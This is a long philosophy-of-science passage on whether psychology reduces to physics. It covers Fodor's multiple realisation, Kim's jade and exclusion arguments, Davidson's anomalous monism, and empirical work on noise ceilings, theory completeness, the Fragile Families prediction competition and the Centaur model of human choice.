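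In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) turned this idea into an argument about every special science. Suppose a special science has a law that *F* events bring about *G* events. To reduce this law by Nagel's method, we need a law of physics that *P* events bring about *Q* events, and bridge laws linking *F* to *P* and *G* to *Q*.

*P* and *Q* also have to be kinds, meaning properties that figure in the laws of a science. Every event in which something ends up within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is a physical event, but no science has a law about ending up there, so this is not a kind. Fodor admitted that he was explaining kinds by laws and could not explain laws without kinds. His argument runs as follows:

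1. A special science reduces to physics only if each of its kinds corresponds, as a matter of law, to a kind in physics.
2. Special sciences make true generalisations about events that have nothing interesting in common physically.
3. So the only physical description that fits all the events of such a kind is a long list of alternatives: *P*₁ or *P*₂ or *P*₃, and so on.
4. A list of unlike alternatives is not a kind in physics.
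5. So these special sciences do not reduce to physics.

He supported the second premise with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. When the United States stopped putting silver in its quarters in 1965, people spent the new coins and kept the old ones. The law is about monetary exchange, and people exchange money by handing over wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. It would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if all these events belonged to one physical kind. Even if they did, a bridge law would also have to cover every form of money that people could use but never will.

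He had less evidence about psychology. Neuroscientists had found only rough correspondences between mental states and brain states, and he thought it "entirely possible" that brains achieve the same psychological end in different ways. He also thought it increasingly likely that some machines could satisfy psychological descriptions without nerve cells. He accepted that the question was empirical.

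Mill's case for psychology depended on nobody being able to tell one nervous state from another. Fodor, by contrast, argued that we would still need psychology even if brains were on the outside, where everyone could look at them, because neuroscience would not have the kinds that psychological laws are about.

The fourth premise is the most controversial. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. It follows that anything that is either sunlight falling on a green plant or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. Fodor agreed that this is true but denied that it is a law. Sober replies that the law about water boiling above 100°C also covers a list of alternatives, since it applies at 101°C, 102°C and so on. Fodor could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas cheques and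 wampum work in different ways. Sober accepts this difference but sees no reason why it should prevent something from being a law.

### Exceptions in psychology without exceptions in physics

If bridge laws and physical laws had no exceptions, psychological laws would have none either. But people sometimes fail to act on their wants, so a reductionist who accepts this scheme has to find an exception in either physics or the bridge laws. Fodor did not want the unity of science to depend on exceptions in physics. An exception to a bridge law would be worse for a physicalist, because a case of wanting would then not be the physical event that the law requires.

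The problem disappears if the bridge statements list several physical states for one mental state. Suppose that wanting coffee and believing that the café sells it always consists in one of three brain states. The first two always lead to brain states that make up an attempt to get coffee. The third doesn't, perhaps because a small stroke has cut a connection. Someone in the third state wants coffee but doesn't try to get it, so she is an exception to the psychological law. Her case is still consistent with the laws about the three brain states and with the bridge statement that this want and belief always consist in one of them.

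We could remove the exception by treating the three states as three different wants, each with its own law. Fodor thought we would lose too much by doing this. An economist who did the same would need a separate law for each kind of money and could no longer state Gresham's law. Fodor therefore kept the broad kinds, accepted that laws about them have exceptions, and left more basic sciences to explain those exceptions.

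Differences between brains account for only some of the exceptions to psychological laws. When Ann's phone rings and she doesn't cross the road, her want may consist of the same brain state that took her across yesterday. A strict physical law would therefore have to cover her brain together with the phone, the traffic and everything else that could stop her. But then the physical basis of her want changes whenever the street does, and psychological laws would have exceptions even if all human brains were exactly alike.

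Multiple realisation also affects laws that are statistical to begin with. Suppose there are two brain states in which someone can want something, and that 90 per cent of people in the first try to get it but only 60 per cent of people in the second do. Sober shows that the psychologist's figure is a weighted average:

P(tries, given the want) = 0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the proportion of people with the want who are in the first state. If *w* is two thirds, 80 per cent of them try. If *w* falls to one third, only 70 per cent do, although nothing has changed in how either brain state works. Sober doubts that such a figure could be a law if laws have to hold at all times. It could still be a useful approximate generalisation about a population in which the proportions are stable.

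### Jade

Fodor did not explain why a list of dissimilar physical kinds cannot itself be a kind. Kim (1992) gave an explanation in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* and used it to argue against Fodor.

The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they should not regard "jade is green" as well confirmed. Kim concludes that jade is not a kind that can figure in laws, because each case that fits a genuine law gives us some reason to expect the next case to fit it too.

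*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical example. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. All of them also have "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though no one with lupus has taken it.

We can divide any class in two, for instance emeralds into African ones and the rest. According to Kim, "emeralds are green" is still a law because African emeralds are like other emeralds in the ways that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, are not alike in those ways.

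Kim then asks why pain should be different from jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired. If pain in Martians depends on a completely different mechanism, the human evidence gives us no reason to expect Martians to become anxious. Millikan also concludes that if psychological properties are multiply realised, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be separate sciences.

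Kim's argument rests on the principle that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. He thought no serious physicalist could accept that pain has powers its physical basis lacks. Fodor therefore faces a dilemma. If the realisers of pain differ in their causal powers, there is no single law about pain, and so no law that physics fails to reduce. If their powers are the same, we have no reason to count them as different physical kinds, and one bridge law will cover them all.

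The dilemma is less clear-cut than this suggests, because realisers can differ in many of their powers and still share the ones a law depends on. Helium and nitrogen differ chemically, but the gas law applies to both because it depends on the number of molecules and their energy, not on what they are made of. The shared feature is physical, so the reduction succeeds. A mechanical till and an electronic calculator are a harder case, because they have very little in common physically that explains why both give 12 for 7 plus 5. Yet someone who has only used electronic calculators can reasonably expect the till to give 12, because people designed both machines to add.

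Natural selection could have a similar effect on pain. If many kinds of animals evolved states that make them avoid injury, evidence that pain makes one kind avoid whatever caused it is some reason to expect the same of another, even if their nerves are very different. That evidence gives us much less reason to expect both kinds to become anxious when pain comes at random, unless anxiety also helped them survive. So some generalisations about pain might hold across different realisers, while others hold only within one.

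### One species at a time

Kim, who did not think psychology was a pseudoscience, proposed reducing it separately for each species or type of physical structure. A bridge law would take the form "if something is human, it is in pain if and only if it is in brain state *N*". We could then use Nagel's method to derive the laws of human pain from this bridge law and the laws of neuroscience. Reptiles and Martians would need other bridge laws. We would therefore have several theories of pain, just as we have a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite but no theory of jade.

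Even a single species may be too broad a group. For most people, language depends mainly on the left half of the brain, but for about a quarter of strongly left-handed people it depends mainly on the right. Kim replies that neuroscientists' research on human brains would hardly be worth doing if those brains did not have much in common. He adds that even if everyone's brain worked differently, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology. Because people differ, he expects the more detailed laws of human psychology to be statistical or hedged.

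But the narrower the reduction, the less of psychology it recovers. If we need new bridge laws for Ann and for each of her neighbours, we can derive a law about Ann but not one about people in general. If her brain also changes with age, we may need new bridge laws for her every few years. The shorter the period each set of bridge laws covers, the closer we come to merely explaining individual events.

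Block had raised a different objection, that reductions like these do not explain what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that these pains have similar causes and effects, and that a functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, can say no more than this. He also suggests that we have a *concept* of pain but that no single property in the world corresponds to it. Sober thinks that if some psychologists explain things by pain as such, and not just by human pain, then a reduction of human pain leaves part of psychology unreduced.

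### Are there laws about pain?

Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, replied that pain is not comparable to jade, because jade is merely two minerals under one name, while pain has laws of its own. He argued that philosophers cannot rule out such laws by reflecting on the variety of pain's physical bases. In a passage that Loewer quotes, he wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". He admitted that he could not explain how such different mechanisms produce the same regularities, but he thought the success of the special sciences was evidence that they do.

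He also argued that scientists should prefer the strongest claim that fits their evidence. Suppose that certain brain states in people and in dogs make them avoid whatever caused those states. A stronger claim is that these brain states are all pains and that pain makes any creature avoid its cause. This claim also applies to octopuses. Sober objects that scientists need not choose between the two claims, since anyone who accepts the stronger also accepts the weaker. We can also make any claim stronger by adding something irrelevant to it. And a reductionist could accept the stronger claim and explain it by physics.

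Researchers can test whether such generalisations extend to very different animals. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid, and they then avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects, though they had previously preferred it. They came to prefer a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic. Rats in pain behave in much the same way, though their last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. This is some evidence for Fodor, but it is not decisive, because the anaesthetic blocks channels in nerve cells that both animals inherited from that ancestor. Researchers also disagree about whether octopuses feel pain.

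Weber's law may be a better example, since it holds roughly for many animals with very different senses and nervous systems. But these animals depart from it in different ways, so a more exact law might have to be specific to a species or a sense.

### Does physics still explain each case?

Putnam argued in 1975 that physics can fail to explain even a single event. In his example, a cubical peg, fifteen sixteenths of an inch on each side, passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought the sizes and shapes explain this. A description of every particle in the peg and the board would, in his view, be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because most of the detail makes no difference.

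Sober replies that an explanation can give more detail than someone wants and still explain. Scientists who discover which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer are explaining why smokers get cancer, even if different brands contain different ingredients. The psychologist's explanation of Ann's behaviour is more general, because it also applies to people whose brains work differently. The neuroscientist's goes deeper, and could reveal, for example, that Ann is less likely than most people to act on what she wants. Sober thinks neither kind is better in itself.

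Sober extends the argument to laws. If each realiser of *F* leads to some realiser of *G*, and we know all the realisers of both, then *F* leads to *G*. The derivation contains long lists, but he sees no reason why that should stop it from explaining the law. Block nearly agrees. He points out that explaining every case of a law reduces it in one sense but not in another, because we still lack a uniform explanation. He thinks it matters little which of these we call reduction.

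This answers the earlier worry about the physicist who explains a million people's actions without noticing that they have anything in common. With the lists, she could tell which of the million wanted something. But she would have to get the lists from someone who could already recognise wants, and the lists would not cover a realiser nobody had thought of. Sober's argument therefore shows that physics could explain a psychological law once we had complete lists, not that physicists could have discovered the law without psychology.

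### Finer psychological kinds

Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, object that Kim's separate reductions do not explain why broad concepts such as pain work so well. They propose dividing mental states by what they do instead of by species. If two physical mechanisms produce the same main effect in different ways, they argue, their side effects will differ in some circumstances. A psychologist can use these differences to define two sub-types of the mental state, each with only one kind of physical basis. She can then derive laws about the sub-types by Nagel's method, and recover the original law by ignoring the side effects.

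The physicist Richard Feynman described teaching himself to count off a minute in his head and finding that he could read while counting but not talk. The statistician John Tukey could talk while counting but not read. Feynman was saying the numbers to himself, whereas Tukey was picturing a tape with numbers on it. A psychologist could distinguish these two kinds of counting without examining anyone's brain, and still make a generalisation about counting that covers both men.

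This may not always work. Esfeld and colleagues require the sub-types to be definable in the special science's own terms. But perhaps only a drug that disables one brain mechanism and not another would reveal the difference between them. A psychologist could record who loses the ability after taking the drug, but she would need chemistry to say what the drug was. Their genetics example has a similar gap. They reason that any molecular difference between two versions of a gene *could* affect an organism's survival in some environment, but geneticists might need molecular biology to describe that environment.

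### How common is multiple realisation?

It may be rare for one mental state to have different physical bases. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had created much of the apparent variety by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. A hungry person and a hungry octopus are in the same state if we say only that both look for food, but a finer description would distinguish them, because they look for different food in different ways and stop for different reasons. Brains can also look alike when described coarsely. Neuroscientists have mapped corresponding areas in the brains of different mammals since the early twentieth century, and have learned much of what they know about human vision from monkeys. Bechtel and Mundale thought this would have been impossible if the same functions had unrelated physical bases in different species.

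Their argument is strongest for closely related animals, and it does not show that we *ought* to describe minds and brains in equal detail. If the coarse description of hunger supports a true generalisation about people and octopuses, a psychologist has a reason to keep that description, and Fodor can ask what physical kind corresponds to it.

The American philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set stricter conditions for multiple realisation. Two things must do the same job but belong to different kinds according to some other science. The differences between them must also affect *how* they do the job, not merely match differences in the result. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count as multiple realisation, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two arms that the user pushes down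 do count. People whose eyes have slightly different light-sensitive pigments also match colours slightly differently, so their eyes are not two ways of producing exactly the same colour vision.

By this standard, Polger and Shapiro find few convincing cases among minds. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* they deny that multiple realisation is widespread enough to explain why there are special sciences. One apparent case comes from experiments that Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported in 2000. They rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets learned to see with it. But the rerouted fibres changed that part of the brain so that its cells responded to lines at particular angles, in an arrangement resembling the one in normal visual areas. The physical basis was therefore not entirely different. The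 ability was not quite the same either, because the ferrets saw less sharply than usual.

The cells and connections in a nerve circuit can also vary a great deal. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit drives part of the stomach. Its three groups of cells fire in turn in a regular rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the properties of the cells and the strength of the connections between them. About 450,000, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some produced almost indistinguishable rhythms with very different settings. Later measurements showed that the number of channels of a given type in the same identified cell can differ two- to fourfold between animals.

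We cannot assume that the average settings of the working circuits describe them. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and two colleagues averaged the settings of many model cells that fired in one pattern, and a model cell with those average settings fired in a different pattern. Cournot had made the same kind of objection to Quetelet's average man.

Whether these circuits count as multiple realisation in Polger and Shapiro's sense is debatable, because they have the same kinds of parts in different amounts and one set of equations describes them all. Anyone who has the equations can calculate which settings will produce the rhythm, without having to find them case by case. That is encouraging for a reductionist, even though no single setting corresponds to the rhythm. But the rhythm of a lobster's stomach is much simpler to derive than a want, and biologists can recognise it from a recording,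 whereas to identify a want they would first have to decide what counts as wanting.

The same circuits also illustrate how exceptions can arise as Fodor described. In 2012 Lamont Tang, Marder and their colleagues warmed the circuits of crabs that had all shown much the same rhythm at ordinary sea temperatures. Above about 23°C the rhythm broke down differently in different animals. A law about the rhythm in cool water would therefore have exceptions in warm water, probably because the circuits already had different settings when their rhythms were alike.

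## Is psychology inexact because we know too little, or because of what minds are?

Someone who had seen the crabs' circuits only in cool water could not have predicted which would fail first as the water warmed, but someone who had measured each circuit's settings might have. If so, the generalisation about the rhythm has exceptions only because we lack information. Mill similarly blamed our failure to predict people on unknown minor causes. In his 1970 essay *Mental Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that beliefs and desires are different, because no amount of information would give us strict laws about them. He then used this supposed lack of laws to argue that mental events are physical.

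### Three premises and an identity

Davidson's first premise is that mental events cause physical events and physical events cause mental ones. Ann's decision to cross the road moves her legs, and light from the café's sign leads her to believe the café is open. Davidson was mainly concerned with states that are about something, such as believing, wanting and intending. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes, pains and tickles seem to fall outside his argument, so the argument leaves open whether there are strict laws about pain.

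His second premise is that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them both. The law may be probabilistic, but it must include everything that could prevent the effect. If the effect still doesn't occur, that can only be due to chance.

The third premise is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. This seems to conflict with the other two. If Ann's decision moved her legs, a strict law covers the decision, yet there are supposed to be no strict laws about decisions.

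Davidson's solution is that one event causes another however we describe them, but a law covers them only under certain descriptions. Suppose the loudest noise in town on Tuesday broke the café's window. There is no law about what Tuesday's loudest noises do to windows. But the noise was also an explosion that produced a pressure wave of a certain strength, and physicists have laws about pressure and glass.

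Ann's decision must likewise have a description that fits a strict law, and by the third premise this description is not mental. Davidson thought that only physics could provide a complete system of strict laws, so he concluded that the description is physical. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so Ann's decision is physical. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because it allows only one kind of event, and anomalous because no strict law applies to mental events as such.

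Davidson's argument, unlike Smart's, needs no evidence about the brain. It yields token identity but rules out the strict laws that type identity would bring. It doesn't identify *which* physical event Ann's decision is. Davidson accepted that someone could know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single decision described as a decision. He later added that strict laws would describe the matter and forces in a whole region of space, so the relevant physical description might cover far more than Ann or her brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that this makes his physicalism very weak, since even "it happened in the Milky Way" is a physical description of a thought.

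### Why there should be no strict laws about beliefs

Davidson's argument against strict laws in purely psychological terms is short. A blow to the head can always stop someone from doing what she has decided to do, and psychology has no terms of its own for blows to the head. A strict law about decisions would therefore have to mention physical conditions too. Davidson also had to show that such mixed laws are impossible.

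Davidson began with how we find out what people believe. Suppose Ann says that the café shuts at five, and at half past five she walks towards it with her purse. She may have been lying, she may think it is only four o'clock, or she may be on her way to the shop next door. We choose the explanation that best fits everything else she says and does, and part of what we mean by "fits" is that it makes her reasonable. Davidson wrote that we look for a theory that makes a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". People make mistakes, but we can recognise one only if most of what the person thinks makes sense. If we learn tomorrow that Ann had arranged to meet the owner after closing time, we will revise our view of what she believed today.

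Davidson compared assigning beliefs to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If someone's measurements broke this rule, we would suspect the measurements or suppose that the rods had stretched, because we could not assign lengths at all without the rule. Similarly, we could not assign beliefs without standards of rationality. Physics has no counterpart to these standards, and Davidson thought this ruled out strict laws connecting the mental and the physical.

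Suppose a neuroscientist proposes that people believe the café is open if and only if their brains are in state *N*. She then finds Ann in *N*, but Ann tells her friends that the café is shut, bets ten pounds that nobody will be served there, and walks past it to another one. If we go by what makes sense of Ann's behaviour, she doesn't believe the café is open, and the law has an exception. We could instead trust the scanner and say that she does believe it, but Davidson would say that we had changed the subject, because we would no longer be using "belief" for the state that makes sense of what people say and do. He allowed that such a law could be roughly true, and even that some long physical description might happen to fit every case of a belief, but he thought we would never have good reason to trust it as exact.

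He also distinguished two kinds of rough generalisation. We can sharpen a *homonomic* generalisation by adding conditions in the same vocabulary. Physicists improved the gas law in this way when they allowed for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. A *heteronomic* generalisation gives us reason to think that there is a precise law, but we could state that law only in a different vocabulary. The belief-desire generalisation is heteronomic, because we would need the language of physiology to allow for brain haemorrhages.

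Davidson thought that most practical knowledge, and most science, is heteronomic, so being heteronomic does not by itself distinguish psychology from geology. Fodor also left it to more basic sciences to explain exceptions in all the special sciences. Davidson's claim about psychology is stronger. He thought that beliefs and desires could not figure in a strict law even if we added terms from physics. His argument doesn't rule out defining "glacier" in physical terms as exactly as we like, because we don't decide whether something is a glacier by asking what would be reasonable.

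### Does rationality rule out laws?

Davidson admitted that he had no proof of his third premise. The fact that we can assign a belief only together with many others does not prove it, because he later conceded that all systems of measurement have this feature. He also held that several interpretations of a person might fit all the evidence equally well. But these interpretations might differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and if they differed more deeply, each could have its own laws connecting it to the brain.

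In 1985 Kim tried to tighten the argument. Suppose Ann believes that it is Sunday and that the café is shut on Sundays. She ought to conclude that it is shut today, and Kim thought that drawing such conclusions is part of having such beliefs. If strict bridge laws tied each of these beliefs to a brain state, a law of physics could explain why the first two lead to the third. But the laws of physics could have been different, so people's beliefs would be rationally connected only because of what those laws happen to be. Kim concluded that anyone who thinks this connection is essential to belief must reject the bridge laws.

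But people sometimes fail to put two such beliefs together. Ann may know both facts and still set off for the café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim needs a strict law about which beliefs accompany which, and that Davidson's third premise rules out such laws.

John McDowell argued instead that nobody can write down everything that rationality requires, because our grasp of it is always incomplete. This may be true of what people *ought* to think, but a strict law would predict what they *will* think. Nobody can write down rules for playing perfect chess either, yet someone with a chess program's code can work out exactly which move it will make. William Child pointed to the enormous amount of context we need to understand a particular action, but we would also need an enormous amount of detail to guarantee that a match will light.

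The case of Ann and the scanner supports a more modest conclusion than Davidson's. If the scanner had agreed with our best interpretation of people ten thousand times in a row, we might reasonably trust it over a few odd remarks and a bet. Davidson could say that our concept of belief had begun to change, but he admitted there is no clear line between changing the subject and changing our minds about it. He gave a good reason to think that what people say and do will always count as evidence of what they believe, but this doesn't show that such evidence would ever conflict with the scanner.

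His third premise is also hard to combine with supervenience, which he accepted. If things exactly alike physically must be alike mentally, then anyone in exactly Ann's physical condition and surroundings wants coffee. This generalisation has no exceptions, so it looks like a strict law linking the physical to the mental. In 1993 Davidson suggested that such dependences hold only other things being equal, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy most physicalists. He could also have replied that such a detailed description fits only one person at one moment. No other case could then support the generalisation, and he thought a law's instances must support it. But then we would lack strict laws because brains never exactly repeat themselves, which has nothing to do with rationality.

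### Do causes need strict laws?

Davidson at first assumed his second premise without argument. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that we often know that one thing caused another without believing that it always does. We can be sure that striking a match lit it, although many struck matches don't light. Davidson holds that some strict law covers the match when the event is described in other terms. His view is consistent, but nobody can state the law.

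In 1995 Davidson argued that the idea of a change already involves laws. Suppose Ann's café is the nearest to the station until a new one opens closer. Ann's café is then the second nearest, but nothing has really happened to it. Davidson thought that we have to look for the properties that figure in laws to tell real changes from apparent ones. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hedged laws would also let us do this.

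If hedged laws are enough for causation, Davidson's argument that mental events are physical fails. Ann's decision could move her legs under a hedged law about decisions, so we could no longer infer that the decision has a physical description. A physicalist would then need another argument, such as Smart's appeal to simplicity. The third premise would still stand, because Davidson's case for it doesn't depend on what causation requires.

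### Are mental properties idle?

Critics objected that on Davidson's view, Ann's want has its effects under a physical law, so its being a want seems to make no difference. In the same way, if someone throws a brick with the word "SALE" painted on it through a window, the word has nothing to do with the broken glass.

Davidson replied in 1993 that only events cause things, so it is a mistake to ask which of an event's properties did the causing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because we can still ask whether the window would have broken if the brick had been blank. He therefore added that mental properties make a difference because of supervenience. Events that differ mentally also differ physically, and the physical difference can affect what they cause. But it doesn't follow that symmetry uses up ink just because two of Lewis's dot pictures that differ in symmetry also differ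 in their dots, and the dots determine how much ink a printer needs.

He had a better reply about explanation. Facts about Ann's nerves and muscles can explain why her arm went up, but they don't let us understand the movement as a wave. To understand that, we have to mention that she wanted to greet a friend. That is a good reason to keep psychological explanations, but it doesn't settle whether the want, as a want, affects where her arm goes.

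### Noise ceilings

If psychology is inexact because we lack information, people should become more predictable as we learn more about them. To test this, researchers need to know how well anyone could predict behaviour from the information available.

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. In experiments that John Hey and Chris Orme reported in 1994, people who chose between pairs of gambles and faced the same pairs again some days later changed their answers about a quarter of the time. Suppose that each time someone faces a pair, she picks the gamble she usually prefers with probability 0.85. Her choices on two occasions will then differ 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5 per cent, of the time. Even if we know which gamble she usually prefers, we can predict a single choice correctly only 85 per cent of the time. Researchers call such a limit a noise ceiling.

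How often people change their answers does not by itself determine the ceiling. If people never changed their answers to half of the questions and chose at random on the other half, they would also change a quarter of their answers overall, but the ceiling would be only 75 per cent.

A noise ceiling also depends on what the predictor knows. Someone may choose the safer gamble on Thursday because she has just paid for a car repair. Anyone who knew about the repair might predict her choice more accurately than the ceiling allows. So unstable choices are evidence that something varies between occasions, but not that it varies by chance.

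### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure of how much of the predictable variation in some data a theory captures. They called it completeness:

completeness = (*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*\*),

where *E* is the theory's average error on new data, *E*₀ is the error of a naive rule, and *E*\* is the lowest error possible with the same information. To estimate *E*\*, they used a table that lists every situation in the experiment with the average response people gave to it. This works only if they have many responses to each situation.

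An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), applies the measure to three sets of experiments. In one, 179 students in Zurich reported the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of each of 50 lotteries, half of which involved losses. The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, on which people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, reduced this to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduced it to 67.38. The table's error was 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95 per cent, complete, and expected utility theory was 11 per cent complete.

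So prospect theory predicted almost as well as any theory could using only the prizes and their probabilities. Most of its remaining error came from making the same prediction for everyone, although students valued the same lottery differently. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and made a separate table for each group, the lowest achievable error on the other lotteries was 55.45. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the apparent noise was due to missing information about the students.

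In another experiment, people tried to produce strings of eight coin flips that would look random. The researchers then predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The best existing theory, that people switch between heads and tails too often, was only 14 per cent complete. The researchers already had information that would have allowed better predictions, but the theory did not use it. So we can know too little either because we lack facts about the people and their circumstances or because we lack a theory that makes good use of the facts we have.

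Completeness also depends on the situations the experimenter chooses. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 per cent complete for one set of games and 97 per cent complete for another, in which one move was clearly better than the others against an opponent playing at random.

A theory can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore argued in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) that a good theory should also rule out patterns that people don't show. Prospect theory, as used with the Zurich data, has four adjustable numbers. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) took such numbers from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the Zurich data. On the lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, so only about a third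 of its success came from adjusting it to these students.

### Predicting the lives of families

Predictions of what happens to people over several years have been much less successful. The Fragile Families study followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues reported a competition to predict how the children and their families were doing when the children were 15. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age 9, along with the results at age 15 for half of the families. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

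The organisers compared each team's squared errors with those from guessing the average. The best predictions of grades and hardship reduced these errors by only about a fifth, and the best predictions of the other four outcomes by about a twentieth. If guessing the average typically misses by 10 points, a prediction that reduces squared error by a fifth still misses by about 9. Many teams used elaborate machine learning methods, but the best did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information about each family.

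This poor result doesn't show how predictable the children's lives were, because nobody could observe the same child growing up twice to estimate a noise ceiling. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions fail. They pointed to important events after the age of 9, circumstances the surveys didn't cover, and the difficulty of learning complicated patterns from a few thousand families. Some outcomes also depended on other people's decisions. A parent can lose her job, for example, because her employer closes a factory.

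### Centaur

Experimenters can control people's circumstances far better, and have recently used a language model to predict choices across a wide range of experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues built this model, Centaur, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychological experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The records contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, learning and remembering.

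Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the records of a tenth of the participants, which they had kept out of its training. For each choice, Centaur received a description of the experiment and everything the participant had done so far, and gave a probability to each possible next response. On average, it gave the response people actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for existing psychological models designed for particular tasks and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.) Centaur also predicted choices better than the psychological models when the experimenters changed the story around a familiar task, for example from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a choice between two.

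In two cases where Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling, Centaur exceeded it. It could do this because it used each person's earlier answers, which the usual way of calculating a ceiling ignores.

Critics have mostly questioned whether Centaur is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think, and could in principle be trained on data that have nothing to do with thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same responses, so matching people's responses isn't enough to show that Centaur works as they do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat as many as 256 digits in order, whereas most people manage about seven. Its success in one range of tasks therefore doesn't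 guarantee that it will resemble people outside that range.

These objections don't count against Centaur's predictions in the original tests, but another criticism bears more directly on what those predictions show. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order always to choose a particular option. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices instead of the option the new instructions required. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in people's earlier responses and too little on the task itself. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, we can often predict the tenth press without knowing what she believes the button does.

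### Accuracy and strictness

We can't tell from these results whether Davidson was right. People's choices could be as unpredictable as the decay of a carbon-14 atom and still follow a strict law about chances. The poor predictions in the Fragile Families competition are also what we would expect if the teams lacked important information.

Very accurate predictions would not refute Davidson either. He denied that there are strict laws about beliefs and desires, but he thought that rough generalisations about them were common and useful. Suppose a future Centaur predicted 99 per cent of people's choices. The other 1 per cent might be due to chance, or to headaches and ringing phones that the model had no data on. The predictions could come from a strict law only if the errors were due to chance, and the 99 per cent figure would not show whether they were. Centaur also predicts which button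 someone will press, which can be done without saying what she believes or wants, so even a strict law connecting written instructions with button presses would not be a law about beliefs.

Evidence about the brain would be more relevant. If neuroscientists could identify beliefs from brain states, we could compare their results with the best interpretation of what each person said and did. Davidson's third premise would look less plausible if the two disagreed less often as measurements improved, until the few remaining disagreements looked like chance. It would look more plausible if careful researchers kept finding people like Ann, whose brains were in the state for believing that the café was open while everything else about them made sense only if they believed it was shut.

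## Do psychological causes do any work if physics settles what happens?

Even if neuroscientists could read every want and belief from Ann's brain, the same recordings would show nerve cells setting off the muscles in her legs. It is then hard to see what her wants contribute to the movement. Davidson's critics raised this worry about his theory, and Kim developed it into an argument against the view that the mental depends on the physical but does not reduce to it.

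### The exclusion argument

Kim published several versions of the argument from the 1980s onwards. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental properties are not physical properties.
3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause, unless two causes each bring it about, and people's movements do not regularly have two causes.
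4. So mental properties do not cause people's movements.

A sufficient cause guarantees its effect or, if physical laws are probabilistic, fixes the effect's probability. The exception in the third premise allows for cases like two marksmen who hit the same man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were two separate sufficient causes like this every time anyone moved.

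Karen Bennett replied in 2003 that physicalists need not believe in any such coincidence. Either marksman could have fired without the other, but if a brain state makes up Ann's want, she cannot be in that state without wanting coffee, so it is no coincidence that the two occur together. Kim could still ask what the want adds if the brain state already causes what she does.

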